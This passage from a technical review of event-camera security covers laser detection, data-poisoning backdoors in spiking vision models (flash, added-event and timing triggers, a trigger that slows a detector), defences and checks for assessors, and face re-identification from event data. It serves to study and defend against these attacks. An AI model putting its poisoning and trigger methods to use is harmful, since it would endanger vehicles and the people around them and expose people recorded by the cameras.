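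An assessor can borrow the controls that Domeke and colleagues used for ordinary cameras. If a pulsed light makes a detector fail, the assessor should also test the same lamp with continuous light and with random flashes. Failures under all three conditions would suggest glare or a flood of events. A failure only under the chosen pulses would show that their timing matters, which may call for a different remedy.

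### Detecting the light itself

The sensitivity that makes event cameras vulnerable to fast lights also makes them useful for detecting those lights. Boehrer, Kuijf and Dijk tested this for the Dutch research organisation TNO in *Laser warning and pointed optics detection using an event camera* (2024). Military vehicles carry laser warning sensors because an opponent may use a laser to measure the distance to a target or mark it before firing. In June 2023, the researchers placed a DAVIS346 in a German valley and a pulsed near-infrared laser in a hut on a mountain 2 kilometres away.

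The laser was invisible in the camera's grey image but appeared as a clear spot on a map of event rates. Narrowing the lens opening let in less light but made the spot larger and stronger. Boehrer and colleagues had expected the camera to respond to smaller changes against a darker background. The same effect probably helps an attacker at night, when a light of a given strength would disturb more of the image.

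A moving vehicle shakes its camera, which produces events along every edge in the scene. To imitate this, the researchers hit the tripod during recordings. The laser spot still produced events at a much higher rate than the edges did. Because the laser swept across the valley 25 times a second, the frequency spectrum of its events had peaks at multiples of 25 cycles a second. The energy from the shaking lay mostly below 50 cycles a second and had no such regular peaks. A detector could therefore look for an unusually high event rate, a regular rhythm, or both.

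In a second experiment, the camera stood beside the laser and recorded the beam's reflection from a mirror-like target in the valley, a round trip of 4 kilometres. The laser's rhythm was still detectable in the recording. This method could reveal a telescope or gun sight pointed at the vehicle, because lenses reflect some of the laser light back. However, the target was a reflector chosen to imitate ideal optics, and real lenses may return a weaker signal.

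*Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* describes the trial as showing "early and reliable threat detection". The experiment gives stronger evidence that detection was early than that it was reliable, because the researchers used one laser of known type at a known place and did not measure how often sunlight on water, headlights or flickering lamps would cause a false alarm. Silicon event cameras also respond only to wavelengths between about 300 and 1,100 nanometres, and Boehrer and colleagues call the lack of sensors for longer infrared wavelengths a main obstacle to practical use.

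A camera set up for driving might not be good at this task. *Neuromorphic sensors for defence* (Belhaire, 2025), a presentation from the defence company Thales, shows an event sensor detecting the laser pulses of a golf rangefinder. Thales had to use settings outside the sensor's qualified range, and power consumption rose considerably. According to the presentation, a sensor could be designed with this function built in.

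The useful idea for cars in this work is that software could flag any small area that produces far more events than motion can explain, or repeats them too regularly. It would have to avoid flagging the indicators, brake lights and electronic signs on an ordinary street. A warning would not make a pedestrian hidden by the glare visible, so the system would still need another sensor or a safe way to slow down.

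### Event cameras in surveys of vehicle attacks

Developers who plan security tests often begin with a survey of known attacks. Three recent surveys cover dozens of ways to deceive a vehicle's sensors, but none lists event cameras among the sensors it considers.

| Survey | Basis | Sensors listed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 | Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning, motion sensors |
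| Khan and colleagues | 48 papers from 2019 to 2025 | Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning |
| Gupta and Passerone | Vision systems of connected and self-driving vehicles | Cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors |

The second is *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026). The survey by Zhang and colleagues has the same short title because SoK, short for "systematization of knowledge", is a standard label for surveys in computer security. The search terms published by Khan, Islam and Hasan include cameras, lidar and radar but not event cameras. Zhang and colleagues searched a list of conferences that leaves out AAAI, the artificial-intelligence conference where both Lin and colleagues and Lee and Myung published their attacks, but they added papers from elsewhere that they considered relevant.

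The omission is understandable because event cameras are still mostly in trials, and Ren and colleagues describe research on attacks against event data as scarce. But a "camera" heading in such a survey doesn't automatically cover event cameras. Many of the attacks listed under it use coloured stickers, stripes from rolling shutters or false images. A vehicle could pass tests for all of these even if nobody had tested its event camera with a moving high-contrast pattern or a fast pulse of light.

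## Checking training data for hidden triggers

Flashes of light can make a model fail even if it was trained on clean data, but an attacker who tampers with the training data can teach a model to respond to a flash in a specific way. Researchers have planted such backdoors using added events, flashing lights and changes in timing. One trigger slows the model down instead of changing its output. Most of the studies attack spiking networks that classify simple recordings, such as N-MNIST digits or DVS128 Gesture, and only one attacks an object detector.

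### How poisoned recordings plant a backdoor

If an attacker adds poisoned recordings to the clean ones, the total error that training reduces becomes

E = Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ error(f(x̂ⱼ), c)

The first sum covers the clean recordings xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The second covers recordings x̂ⱼ that contain the trigger, all with the label c the attacker chose. The trigger is often the only thing these recordings have in common, so training reduces the second sum most easily by linking the trigger to c. The developer's own training program does this without modification.

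The share of poisoned recordings in these studies ranges from less than 0.1 percent to 20 percent, but the percentages have different denominators. *Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) tested rates from 0.1 to 10 percent of the whole training set. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reports rates as a percentage of the recordings in one class, so its 10 percent on N-MNIST is 592 recordings, or about 1 percent of the whole training set.

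Most attackers in these studies also change the labels, so a person who replays a poisoned file may notice that someone is clapping in a recording labelled "arm roll". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and checking labels does not reveal the attack.

A study of backdoors should report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered recordings that the model assigns to the target class. A broken model that assigns every gesture to the target class has an attack success rate of 100 percent, but its clean accuracy on 11 equally common gestures is about 9 percent, so nobody would use it. The success rate should exclude recordings that belong to the target class, because assigning them to that class is correct. The study should also report both figures for the same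 network trained without poisoned data, since a trigger may push even a clean model towards the target class.

### Events added to the recording

Abad and colleagues assume that the attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer and secretly poisons it, so it controls both the data and the training. Their simplest trigger is a square that stays in place through all 16 frames of a recording. A square covering 1 percent of the image could be enough on N-MNIST, while CIFAR10-DVS and the gesture dataset needed about 10 percent. In a typical successful attack on the gesture dataset, the attack success rate was 99.3 percent and accuracy on clean recordings was 92.0 percent. A square that moved slightly in each frame had a success rate of 95.8 percent, with the same accuracy on clean recordings.

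A defender could look for a patch that stays active at exactly the same pixels throughout a recording, because no motionless object produces one under steady light.

The most elaborate trigger is a faint pattern that differs for every recording and every frame. A second network generates it and is trained alongside the model under attack, so the attacker must control the training as well as the data. In most settings, this trigger succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on gestures and 100 percent on N-MNIST. Abad and colleagues showed 25 people sets of four images and asked which one contained a trigger. On average, 50.6 percent found the static square and 73.3 percent found the moving one. Only one person (4 percent) found the generated pattern at a low strength, fewer than the 25 percent expected from guessing. At ten times that strength, 96 percent found it.

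Several defences for ordinary images have also been adapted to event data. One of them, STRIP, blends a suspicious input with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer changes. A trigger should keep forcing the same answer, so the answers have unusually low entropy (a measure of how much they vary). With event recordings, the entropy was already about 0.01 on average, compared with about 1 for small photographs, and the values for clean and triggered recordings often overlapped.

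Another defence, spectral signatures, removes training recordings that stand out in the model's internal features, then retrains the model. It removed some legitimate recordings and left enough poisoned ones that the static square trigger worked as often as before on gestures.

Fine-pruning removes part of the network, usually the neurons least active on clean recordings, and then briefly retrains the rest on clean data. Pruning alone lowered accuracy on clean data and left the backdoor in place, but retraining weakened some backdoors considerably. An attacker who expected this defence could keep the backdoor out of the layer being pruned. In a test of this strategy on gestures, the attack succeeded 79 percent of the time before fine-pruning and 89 percent afterwards.

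These triggers alter frames, which an outside attacker often cannot reach. *Event Trojan* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead adds events to the raw stream. One version inserts the same events at the same positions and times in every recording. The other keeps the positions fixed but uses a small network to set the times for each recording. The network learns to give the new timestamps a different pattern from the original ones but a similar average and spread. A check that compares only the average and spread of timestamps could therefore miss the added events.

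Wang and colleagues report that both versions of their attack work even against established defences. They describe an attacker who can alter some training data but cannot control the training. However, their method trains the timing network together with the victim model, which gives the attacker more influence than this suggests. The version with fixed times fits their description better.

### A torch or laser pointer as the trigger

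The triggers described so far exist only in files. *Flashy Backdoor* poisoned a gesture model with digitally drawn flashes, then set off the backdoor with real light in front of a camera.

A steady light does not work because the pixels stop producing events soon after it appears. At a threshold of 0.2, the light would have to grow 22 percent brighter every frame to produce one more ON event in each of 16 frames, and it would end up about 25 times as bright as it started. A flashing light produces ON events each time it turns on and OFF events each time it turns off, without having to get brighter. The digital trigger imitated the flashing by filling the whole image with events in a few frames and leaving at least one normal frame between them.

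The researchers then recorded four people making the gestures, 89 times without flashes and 78 times with them. For the flashes, they used a household torch 20 centimetres from the sensor and an ordinary red laser pointer. At greater distances, the torch's beam spread out too much to produce the trigger properly, but the laser worked from various positions and distances.

A model trained without poison classified 76.4 percent of the normal recordings and 61.5 percent of the flashed ones correctly, and gave the target answer for 9 percent of the flashed ones. The flashes therefore made the clean model less accurate but did not make it favour the target answer. The best poisoned model gave the target answer for 97.86 percent of flashed recordings, averaged over three training runs, and classified 71.5 percent of normal recordings correctly. Across the nine versions in the published table, the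 attack's success rate ranged from 32 to 98 percent. It was highest when the digital flashes contained both ON and OFF events, as most of the real ones did.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can carry over from files to a real camera, even though the training data contained no real flashes. It is less informative about attacks in traffic, because a torch 20 centimetres from the lens is hard to use on a moving car and the study gives only combined results for the torch and the laser. Changing daylight, background motion and bad weather remain untested.

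The researchers tried three defences against the digital triggers, including pruning, which removed 80 percent of the neurons in one layer, and fine-tuning, which retrained the whole model on clean data for a tenth of the original training time. The table lists clean accuracy, then attack success, for a full-image flash in six frames.

| Dataset | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
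|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128 Gesture | 90% / 100% | 48% / 100% | 86% / 47% | 87% / 15% |
| N-MNIST | 99% / 100% | 89% / 70% | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 63% / 96% | 11% / 100% | 62% / 95% | 63% / 95% |

Fine-pruning worked well on the gesture dataset and not at all on the other two, so a defence that works on one dataset still needs testing on others. Checking individual frames was more promising. A frame filled by a flash has almost the same value everywhere, which is easy to detect, but averaging over a whole dataset hides the difference.

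### Recordings with the right labels and the wrong timing

Riaño and colleagues hide the trigger in the timestamps and leave the labels correct. Like the timing attacks on trained models, their method doesn't change the number of ON and OFF events at any pixel, so adding up a recording's events over time does not reveal the trigger.

The tested attacks change the timing of events in one of three ways: squeezing all the events into a short burst, moving them towards the start, or shifting the whole recording in time. The attacker has to know how the victim divides recordings into time bins. Two networks, a convolutional spiking network and a spiking transformer (which uses attention), were trained first on clean data and then on poisoned data. The table gives the results of the most successful timing change for each network.

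| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with poison | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Convolutional | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| N-MNIST | Transformer | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| DVS128 Gesture | Convolutional | 78% | 77% | 84% |
| DVS128 Gesture | Transformer | 93% | 70% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Convolutional | 62% | 54% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Transformer | 60% | 46% | 100% |

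The paper concludes that the attack preserves clean accuracy in most configurations, but in three of these six, accuracy fell by 8 to 23 points. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice such a loss. The attack is a more serious threat in the other three, where accuracy fell by at most two points.

An attack can succeed with very few poisoned recordings. On N-MNIST, poisoning 59 recordings, less than 0.1 percent of the training set, gave a 100 percent success rate. On CIFAR10-DVS, poisoning nine recordings gave an average success rate of 84 percent, and poisoning 45 gave 100 percent. The attack was less effective on the gesture recordings, where altering 48 of the 97 in the target class gave only 84 percent. An N-MNIST model trained on clean data classified at most 1.2 percent of the retimed recordings as the target class, so the poisoned training data caused nearly all of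 the effect.

The usual defences did poorly. STRIP, set to wrongly flag 1 percent of clean recordings, found only about 1 to 2 percent of the triggered ones in almost every test. Spectral signatures found every burst-poisoned recording for the convolutional networks on N-MNIST and gestures, but were unreliable elsewhere. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest input change that makes a model give each answer, identified the target class in 2 of 18 poisoned models. Pruning that could lower accuracy on clean recordings by about 4 percentage points reduced the attack's success rate by at most 28 points, with large differences between training runs.

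A much simpler check worked better. Riaño and colleagues calculate the share of a recording's events that falls into each of 16 time bins:

p(t) = events in bin t / events in the recording

If the events are spread evenly, each of the 16 bins holds 6.25 percent of them, but if someone squeezes them all into one bin, that bin holds 100 percent. The detector compares these shares with those of clean recordings, using measures such as the largest share, the overall spread and any shift in time. At the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, it found every recording with a burst or an early concentration of events, and 93 to 94 percent of the shifted ones. The detector does not need the model, so a developer can use it before training.

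The researchers chose these measures with their own triggers in mind, and they warn that an attacker could design a trigger that avoids them. The detector also needs clean recordings for comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would flag about 600 of the 60,000 clean N-MNIST recordings while finding 59 poisoned ones. Discarding every flagged recording would remove little of the data, but investigating each one by hand would take a long time.

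### Changing the speed, delay or order of frames

*T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) also changes only the timing, but it gives the poisoned recordings false labels. Its triggers alter the playback speed, delay the recording or swap frames. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was close to 100 percent for almost every setting on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than 3 points, although heavy reordering lowered it by up to 9 points on N-Caltech101.

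A delay worked here, while the similar shift tested by Riaño and colleagues almost always failed. The false labels probably explain part of the difference. If a delayed picture of a cat is labelled "aeroplane", the model can reduce its error only by learning the delay or memorising the recording, whereas it can ignore the shift in a correctly labelled picture of an aeroplane and recognise the aeroplane. The two changes also differ because the delay repeats the first frame, while the shift moves events from the end of the recording to the beginning.

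By their published definitions, triggers that delay a recording or change its speed leave at least two identical frames in a row. Noise makes this very unlikely in a real recording with many events, so a program that compares neighbouring frames might catch both triggers. It would miss a trigger that swaps frames, because swapping leaves no duplicates.

Miah and colleagues argue that their triggers barely change the distribution of events. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of shares, and report exactly zero for swapped frames. This can be right only if the calculation ignores which frame each share of events belongs to. If two frames holding 20 and 5 percent of the events trade places, the formula in the paper gives 0.15 × ln 4, or about 0.21. A detector that keeps the frames in order might therefore detect a swap that doesn't show up in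 the paper's statistics.

STRIP could not reliably detect the timing triggers in these tests, but it separated static squares from clean recordings almost perfectly. Abad and colleagues had found it unreliable for similar squares, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the model and how the defender blends the recordings. Attempts to remove the backdoors also mostly failed. In 47 of 63 combinations of dataset, timing trigger and defence, the attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and Miah and colleagues count only seven in which a defence meaningfully weakened it.

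### A trigger that wastes computing time

A backdoor can also make a correct answer arrive too late. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this attack on SpikeYOLO, the spiking detector described earlier, using the Gen1 driving recordings.

Like many detectors, SpikeYOLO first proposes far more boxes than there are objects, often with several overlapping boxes around the same car. A final step, called non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next remaining box. If few boxes overlap enough for deletion, the program has to compare almost every box with every other. For N boxes, the number of comparisons is then

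N(N − 1) / 2

There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 boxes and about 50 million among 10,000, so ten times as many boxes can require a hundred times as much work.

Baek and colleagues added trigger events and many false boxes to up to 20 percent of the training samples and left the true boxes in place. The detector learned to propose thousands of boxes when it received the trigger. Non-maximum suppression deleted most of them, so the final result could look almost normal.

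The strongest trigger was noise spread across the whole image. The table compares it with a small patch of events at the same poisoning rate. Accuracy is mAP, as in the earlier comparison of detectors.

| Detector | mAP | Boxes before suppression | Suppression time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.7 | – | 0.17 ms | 42.6 ms |
| Poisoned, patch | 37.1 | 5,848 | 2.34 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Poisoned, noise | 35.1 | 10,495 | 6.66 ms | 49.5 ms |

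The paper reports that the noise increased processing time up to 38-fold, but this figure covers only the suppression step. Total time rose by about 7 milliseconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 11 centimetres. The measurements also fit the rule that suppression time grows with the square of the number of boxes. At half the poisoning rate, the noise produced 7,029 boxes and suppression took 2.87 milliseconds. At the higher rate, it produced 1.5 times as many boxes and suppression took 2.3 times as long.

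The attack also lowered the model's score on ordinary input from 66.6 to 56.7, counting a box as correct if it had at least 50 percent overlap. A developer with a good reference model should notice that loss. The patch lowered the score only to 61.9, so it would be harder to notice, but it caused a smaller delay.

Baek and colleagues repeated the test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the kind a robot might carry, and suppression took 3.87 times as long as normal. Minimum processor use rose from 53 to 75 percent, which leaves less capacity for other tasks such as planning or control. Peak use was 100 percent with and without the attack, so an alarm based only on peak use would not detect it.

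STRIP was hardly better than guessing: when the researchers allowed false alarms on 5 percent of clean inputs, it found fewer than 10 percent of the triggered ones. They recommend monitoring the number of candidate boxes and the suppression time. Capping the number of boxes would also limit the delay. With a cap of 1,000, suppression needs at most 499,500 comparisons, but the program may discard a pedestrian's box if the false ones have higher confidence.

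### Training spread over many devices

In federated learning, each device trains a shared model on its own recordings and sends a coordinator only the changes to the weights. According to the summary in *Flashy Backdoor*, an attack named Spikewhisper divides a trigger among several malicious participants. Each inserts its part into a different slice of time, and the combined attack succeeds more often than one that concentrates the trigger in a single slice. The coordinator never receives the recordings, so checks have to focus on the participants, their updates and the finished model.

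### Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

A customer who buys a trained model may not have access to its training data. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's weights. It relies on the idea that a backdoor biases the model toward the attacker's target answer.

For each class, the program searches for an artificial input that favours that class over all the others as strongly as possible. It measures this using the running totals inside the last layer of spiking neurons, because those totals can reveal a bias too small to change the number of pulses. The result is one margin per class. The program then fits a statistical curve to all the margins except the largest and calculates

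p = 1 − H(r)^K

Here r is the largest margin, H(r) is the probability that an ordinary margin is no larger than r, and K is the number of classes. The test flags the model if p is below 0.05. With 11 classes, p is 0.054 when H(r) = 0.995, so the model passes, and 0.011 when H(r) = 0.999, so the test flags it. The formula uses the power K because the largest of 11 margins is likely to be fairly large even in a clean model.

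Across three datasets, the test missed 2 of 90 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean ones. Checking a gesture model took 14.5 minutes on a fast graphics processor, compared with almost 19 minutes to train it. When Li and colleagues trained backdoored models to evade the test, the models avoided detection only after their accuracy on clean data and their attack success fell sharply.

Miah and colleagues got much weaker results with the same test. It detected most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101, not even the static square. They used a different network for N-Caltech101, so an assessor should first try the test on deliberately poisoned copies of the network being assessed.

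Li and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by limiting the size of the inputs to neurons early in the network. They set the limits using a small set of unlabeled clean recordings. The limits reduce clean accuracy, so a combined version uses the limited model only when the original gives the suspected target answer. The table shows results on gestures, again with clean accuracy first and attack success second.

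| Method | Static square | Moving square | Sample-specific pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Fine-tuning with correct labels | 56% / 4% | 70% / 6% | 89% / 3% |
| Limits for every recording | 72% / 30% | 83% / 30% | 90% / 8% |
| Limits for suspicious recordings only | 96% / 20% | 96% / 38% | 92% / 3% |

The attack success rate of 2.81 percent in the abstract is the best result, achieved against the sample-specific pattern. The simpler squares remained more effective, and results for the moving square varied widely between models. Replacing a poisoned model with an untampered one, if available, is safer than repairing it.

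### What an assessor can check

An assessor should first ask who recorded each file, with which sensor and settings, and who later labelled, converted or stored it. Checksums can show that a file has changed since someone calculated them, but not that it was clean at the time. Obtaining the raw events and converting them again also helps because, as Wang and colleagues point out, this removes any trigger that exists only in the converted grids.

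The next check is to compare the recordings' timing with that of trusted recordings from the same kind of sensor. Useful statistics include the share of events in each time bin, repeated frames, and events at one pixel that are closer together than the refractory period allows. The comparison should cover individual recordings as well as averages for each class and supplier, because nine poisoned recordings among 900 hardly change a class average but were enough for an 84 percent attack success rate on CIFAR10-DVS.

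To test the finished model, an assessor can add plausible triggers to trusted recordings, such as flashes, delays, changes of speed and bursts of noise, and count the model's answers by class. Wrong answers that fall mostly in one class are a warning sign of a backdoor but not proof, because random events can also push an untampered model towards one answer, as in the tests by Büchel and colleagues. Testing a second model of the same design, trained only on trusted data, would help to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. A model that passes may still respond to a trigger that the assessor did not try.

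The assessor should test latency separately, on the computer that the vehicle or robot will use. The test should include crowded scenes, flickering lamps and heavy noise, and the assessor should record accuracy, the number of candidate boxes and the longest response times. The longest times matter because an average of 49.5 milliseconds meets a 50-millisecond limit even if many individual results arrive too late.

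## Protecting the people recorded

Recordings used for training and testing often show people. Event cameras have a reputation for protecting these people's privacy because they store no images and their raw output looks to a human viewer like a sparse pattern of edges. Ahmad, Morerio and Del Bue (2023) write in *Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization* that event cameras offer privacy by design "to some extent".

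Software can defeat this protection by reconstructing a greyscale image in which a face is recognisable, or by identifying a person directly from the events. A defence against one method does not always work against the other.

### Rebuilding a picture from events

The simplest reconstruction adds up each pixel's events to estimate its brightness at time t:

ln I(t) ≈ ln I(0) + C · (ON events − OFF events)

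This sum alone makes poor pictures, because the starting brightness I(0) is unknown and false events accumulate. If leakage produces one false ON event every ten seconds at a threshold of 0.2, a pixel under constant light appears 3.3 times as bright after a minute.

E2VID, a network from 2019, was trained on examples to correct such errors. It divides the events into short consecutive windows, converts each window into a voxel grid and outputs one grey image per window. Its memory carries information forward from earlier windows, so a cheek that currently produces no events can keep its previous grey value. Where events are missing, the network fills in plausible values based on its training, so the image mixes measurements with guesses.

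Later networks include FireNet, which is smaller and faster, ET-Net, which uses attention, and E2HQV (2024), which aims for higher image quality. In *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams*, Müller, Kocsis and Stache (2026) chose FireNet, as they consider the newest methods hard to use across different sensors. Most of the other privacy tests below use E2VID. An attacker with a newer network, or one retrained for the sensor, might recover more than these tests show.

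Faces reconstructed from event data often retain fine details, according to *E2PRIV* (Adra, 2025). In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Effect of Privacy Preservation Strategies on Event-to-Image Reconstruction*, Tamgaç (2026) tested how recognisable such faces are. Tamgaç converted 300 video clips of faces into simulated events, reconstructed the images with E2VID and had a standard face-recognition network identify the person from six candidates. The network was right in 97.5 percent of the clips in which software found a face, and in 92.5 percent of all clips. The reconstructed images were poor, with a structural similarity to the original frames of only 0.37 (identical images score 1), so a low image-quality score does not show that a face is unrecognisable.

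But the test was fairly easy because the 300 clips covered 291 identities, so the correct candidate must usually have come from the same clip, with the same lighting and hairstyle. *Privacy Risks in Event-Based Cameras* (Ali Ali, 2026), another Delft thesis, used different clips of each of 51 people. The right person ranked first 51 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing.

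Ahmad and colleagues tested real recordings of people walking past four surveillance cameras. Given pictures rebuilt from the events, an existing image-search network found the right person among 11 in 67.8 percent of searches. The network used the whole body, so clothing probably helped.

### Identifying a person without a picture

In *EventFace*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify faces directly from events. They started with a face-recognition network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small set of additional weights on events from 100 people. They then added a component that compares successive moments to capture how the head moves. The input is four images of event counts, each covering 50 milliseconds.

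The network identified the right person in 94.19 percent of tests. The test set contained at most 31 people, none of whom appeared in the training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well the network would search a database of thousands. It is more worrying that an attacker could adapt a public face-recognition network to event data with recordings of only about a hundred people. Before any training on events, the network's equal error rate, the point at which it accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person, was 28.8 percent. The additional weights lowered it to 7.1 percent, and the motion component lowered it to 5.35 percent.

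The wide dynamic range of event cameras can make them worse for privacy than ordinary cameras in poor light. Meng and colleagues compared recordings made in poor light with recordings of the same people in normal light. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, event recordings of the same person averaged 0.51 and those of different people 0.15. For colour images, the averages were 0.27 and 0.14, so the dark images could barely be used to tell people apart.

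A network does not need a face to identify someone. In *AnonyNoise*, Bendig, Schuster and colleagues (2024) trained networks to identify people in three kinds of recording. The networks were right 98.3 percent of the time for six people making gestures, 72.5 percent for 20 people whose recordings showed only one eye, and 59.1 percent for the 11 walkers in the data from Ahmad and colleagues. Each recording of a walker covered only 33 milliseconds, much less than one step, so the network must have relied more on outline and clothing than on gait. Longer recordings would also reveal gait to an attacker.

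### Why two studies from April 2026 disagree

Meng and colleagues also considered an attacker who steals raw events and reconstructs pictures from them. They conclude that reliable identification from these pictures "may pose significant challenges". In the same month, Müller and colleagues, who tested something different, treated reconstruction as a severe threat to privacy.

| | Meng and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
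|---|---|---|
| Source of motion | People nodded or shook their heads | A robot arm moved the camera while people read short texts |
| Events per reconstruction | 200 milliseconds | A continuous recording |
| Reconstruction network | E2VID and a sparse version of it | FireNet |
| Measure | Inspection by eye | Similarity score from a face-recognition network |
| Result | Blurred, noisy faces | 0.713 for two recordings of the same person |

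The time window probably explains much of the difference. Reconstruction networks build an image from successive windows, and 200 milliseconds provides little data. It may cover only part of a nod, which leaves out edges parallel to the movement. A camera that keeps moving can record more parts of the face.

The measures differ just as much. Meng and colleagues gave no matching score for their rebuilt pictures, and Tamgaç's results show poor pictures can still match. Müller and colleagues computed a score, but they compared reconstructions with each other, which is easier than matching a reconstruction to a passport photo. They also gave no score for two different real people. Their artificial replacement faces scored 0.118 against the originals, which suggests unrelated faces score far below 0.713.

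The two results are compatible, because a very short recording may give a bad picture and a longer one a recognisable face. Running one face-recognition network on pictures rebuilt from 200 milliseconds, one second and five seconds of the same recordings would test this. A bad picture from a short recording protects privacy less than it seems to, because EventFace identified 94 percent of people from the same 200 milliseconds of events.

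Meng and colleagues also tried to rebuild faces from the network's stored templates, the lists of numbers it uses to compare people, but got only vague, face-like shapes. A stolen template might still identify the person it came from in any system that uses the same network.

### How sensor settings and scenes change the risk

Ali Ali changed one simulated sensor setting at a time and repeated the attack on the same 51 people. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

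| Change | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 51% |
| Pixel bandwidth from 200 to 100 hertz | 30 | 59% |
| ON threshold from 0.2 to 0.15, OFF threshold from 0.2 to 0.25 | 27 | 53% |
| Both thresholds from 0.2 to 0.1 | 15 | 29% |
| Leakage from 0.1 to 5 false events per pixel per second | 11 | 22% |
| Resolution from 346 × 260 to 640 × 480 | 5 | 10% |

The thesis calls the bandwidth result a "privacy paradox" and attributes it to slower pixels removing noise before the reconstruction. This is plausible, but the difference is only four people out of 51, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that narrowing the bandwidth did not protect anyone.

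More leakage had a much larger effect, but it adds about 450,000 false events a second on this sensor, and the owner's model would have to handle them too. The attacker's networks had not learned to handle this noise, and an attacker who retrained them or filtered the events first might recover much of the loss. Lower thresholds should record more of a face, so the drop to 29 percent may also reflect a mismatch with the reconstruction network. Ali Ali attributes the low figure at the higher resolution mainly to comparing faces recorded at two different resolutions.

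The results also varied greatly between clips. Ali Ali suggests that people who move their heads more are easier to identify because they produce more events, but did not measure the movement. If so, a setting that protects someone sitting still may fail when the person turns round.

Distance and crowding also affect how well a network can find people in event data. In a third Delft thesis, *Structural Information Leakage in Event-Based Camera Streams Without Explicit Reconstruction*, Mocanu (2026) trained networks to mark where people were without identifying them. On recordings made for robots, the marked area overlapped the true box by up to 57 percent with 40 milliseconds of events. On driving recordings, where people were small and rare, the overlap was at most about 3 percent, although it was around 90 percent for the road. Knowing that someone is present can be sensitive even without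 a name, for example when it shows whether a house is empty.

### What each protection costs

The table compares four protections. The first two rows come from tests by Ahmad and colleagues, where the useful task was to recognise the same walking person on another camera.

| Protection | Attacker's result, before and after | Useful task, before and after | Tested against an attacker who knows the method? |
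|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 75% of the data by scrambling | 67.8% → 30.9% | Re-identification: 63.7% → 29.4% | Not in this comparison |
| Learned scrambling | 67.8% → 8.9% | Re-identification: 63.7% → 59.2% | Yes, with a network trained to undo it |
| Learned noise (AnonyNoise) | 98.3% → 40.0% | Gesture recognition: 92.4% → 80.7% | Yes, with retrained identification and denoising networks |
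| Synthetic faces | Similarity 0.713 → 0.118 | Face-detection confidence: 0.937 → 0.894 | No |

**Encryption.** The scrambling in the table comes from a 2021 method that moves events to other positions and flips their polarities. With full encryption, the owner must decrypt a recording before a model can use it. This protects files in storage and in transit, but not from someone with access to the running system. Partial encryption lets a model work on the protected data, but in this test it reduced the useful accuracy by more than half, and the attacker's accuracy was still well above the 9 percent expected from guessing.

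An established cipher should withstand an attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key, whereas an encryption scheme designed specifically for events needs its own security analysis. Even a perfect cipher does not hide how much data the camera sends. An event camera sends little when nothing moves, so someone who can observe only the data rate could probably tell when a room is occupied, unless the system pads the stream to a constant rate.

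**Learned scrambling.** Ahmad and colleagues trained a small network to alter the voxel grid so that E2VID can no longer make a good picture from it. Training minimises

error = [1 − S(altered grid, original grid)] + S(rebuilt picture, real picture) + re-identification error

where S is structural similarity. The network has to spoil the picture while keeping the grid similar enough to recognise the same walker elsewhere.

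Scrambling the recordings reduced the attacker's success to the level of guessing. The researchers then trained another network on pairs of original and scrambled recordings, as an attacker with access to the camera could, and the search succeeded only 9.1 percent of the time. This network was as simple as the one that did the scrambling, so a larger one might do better.

A more basic weakness is that the method preserves re-identification, so the system can still follow a person from camera to camera. Anyone who learns the person's name at one camera can attach it to every other sighting. Bendig and colleagues make this objection and treat re-identification itself as the attack.

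**Learned noise.** AnonyNoise changes a grid of event counts X into

X′ = X + σ · n

where n is random noise and σ is its strength, which a small network chooses separately for each cell. During training, a second network tries to identify the person and a third tries to recognise the gesture. The identifying network keeps learning, so the noise has to work against an opponent that adapts. Afterwards, Bendig and colleagues fixed the noise network and retrained the attacker on protected recordings, which is how they obtained the 40 percent in the table. Adding a denoising network barely helped the attacker.

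Ordinary random noise with similar protection (36.7 percent identified) lowered gesture accuracy to 66.3 percent, so carefully chosen noise preserved much more of the useful information. The advantage was smaller for recordings of a single eye, where AnonyNoise lowered identification from 72.5 to 25.0 percent and emotion recognition from 77.1 to 55.7 percent. Ordinary noise lowered them to 32.5 and 55.0 percent.

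The drop also understates the remaining risk, because the attacker still did far better than chance, which is about 17 percent among six people and 5 percent among 20. The method produces altered grids instead of events, so it protects people only if the owner deletes the raw recording.

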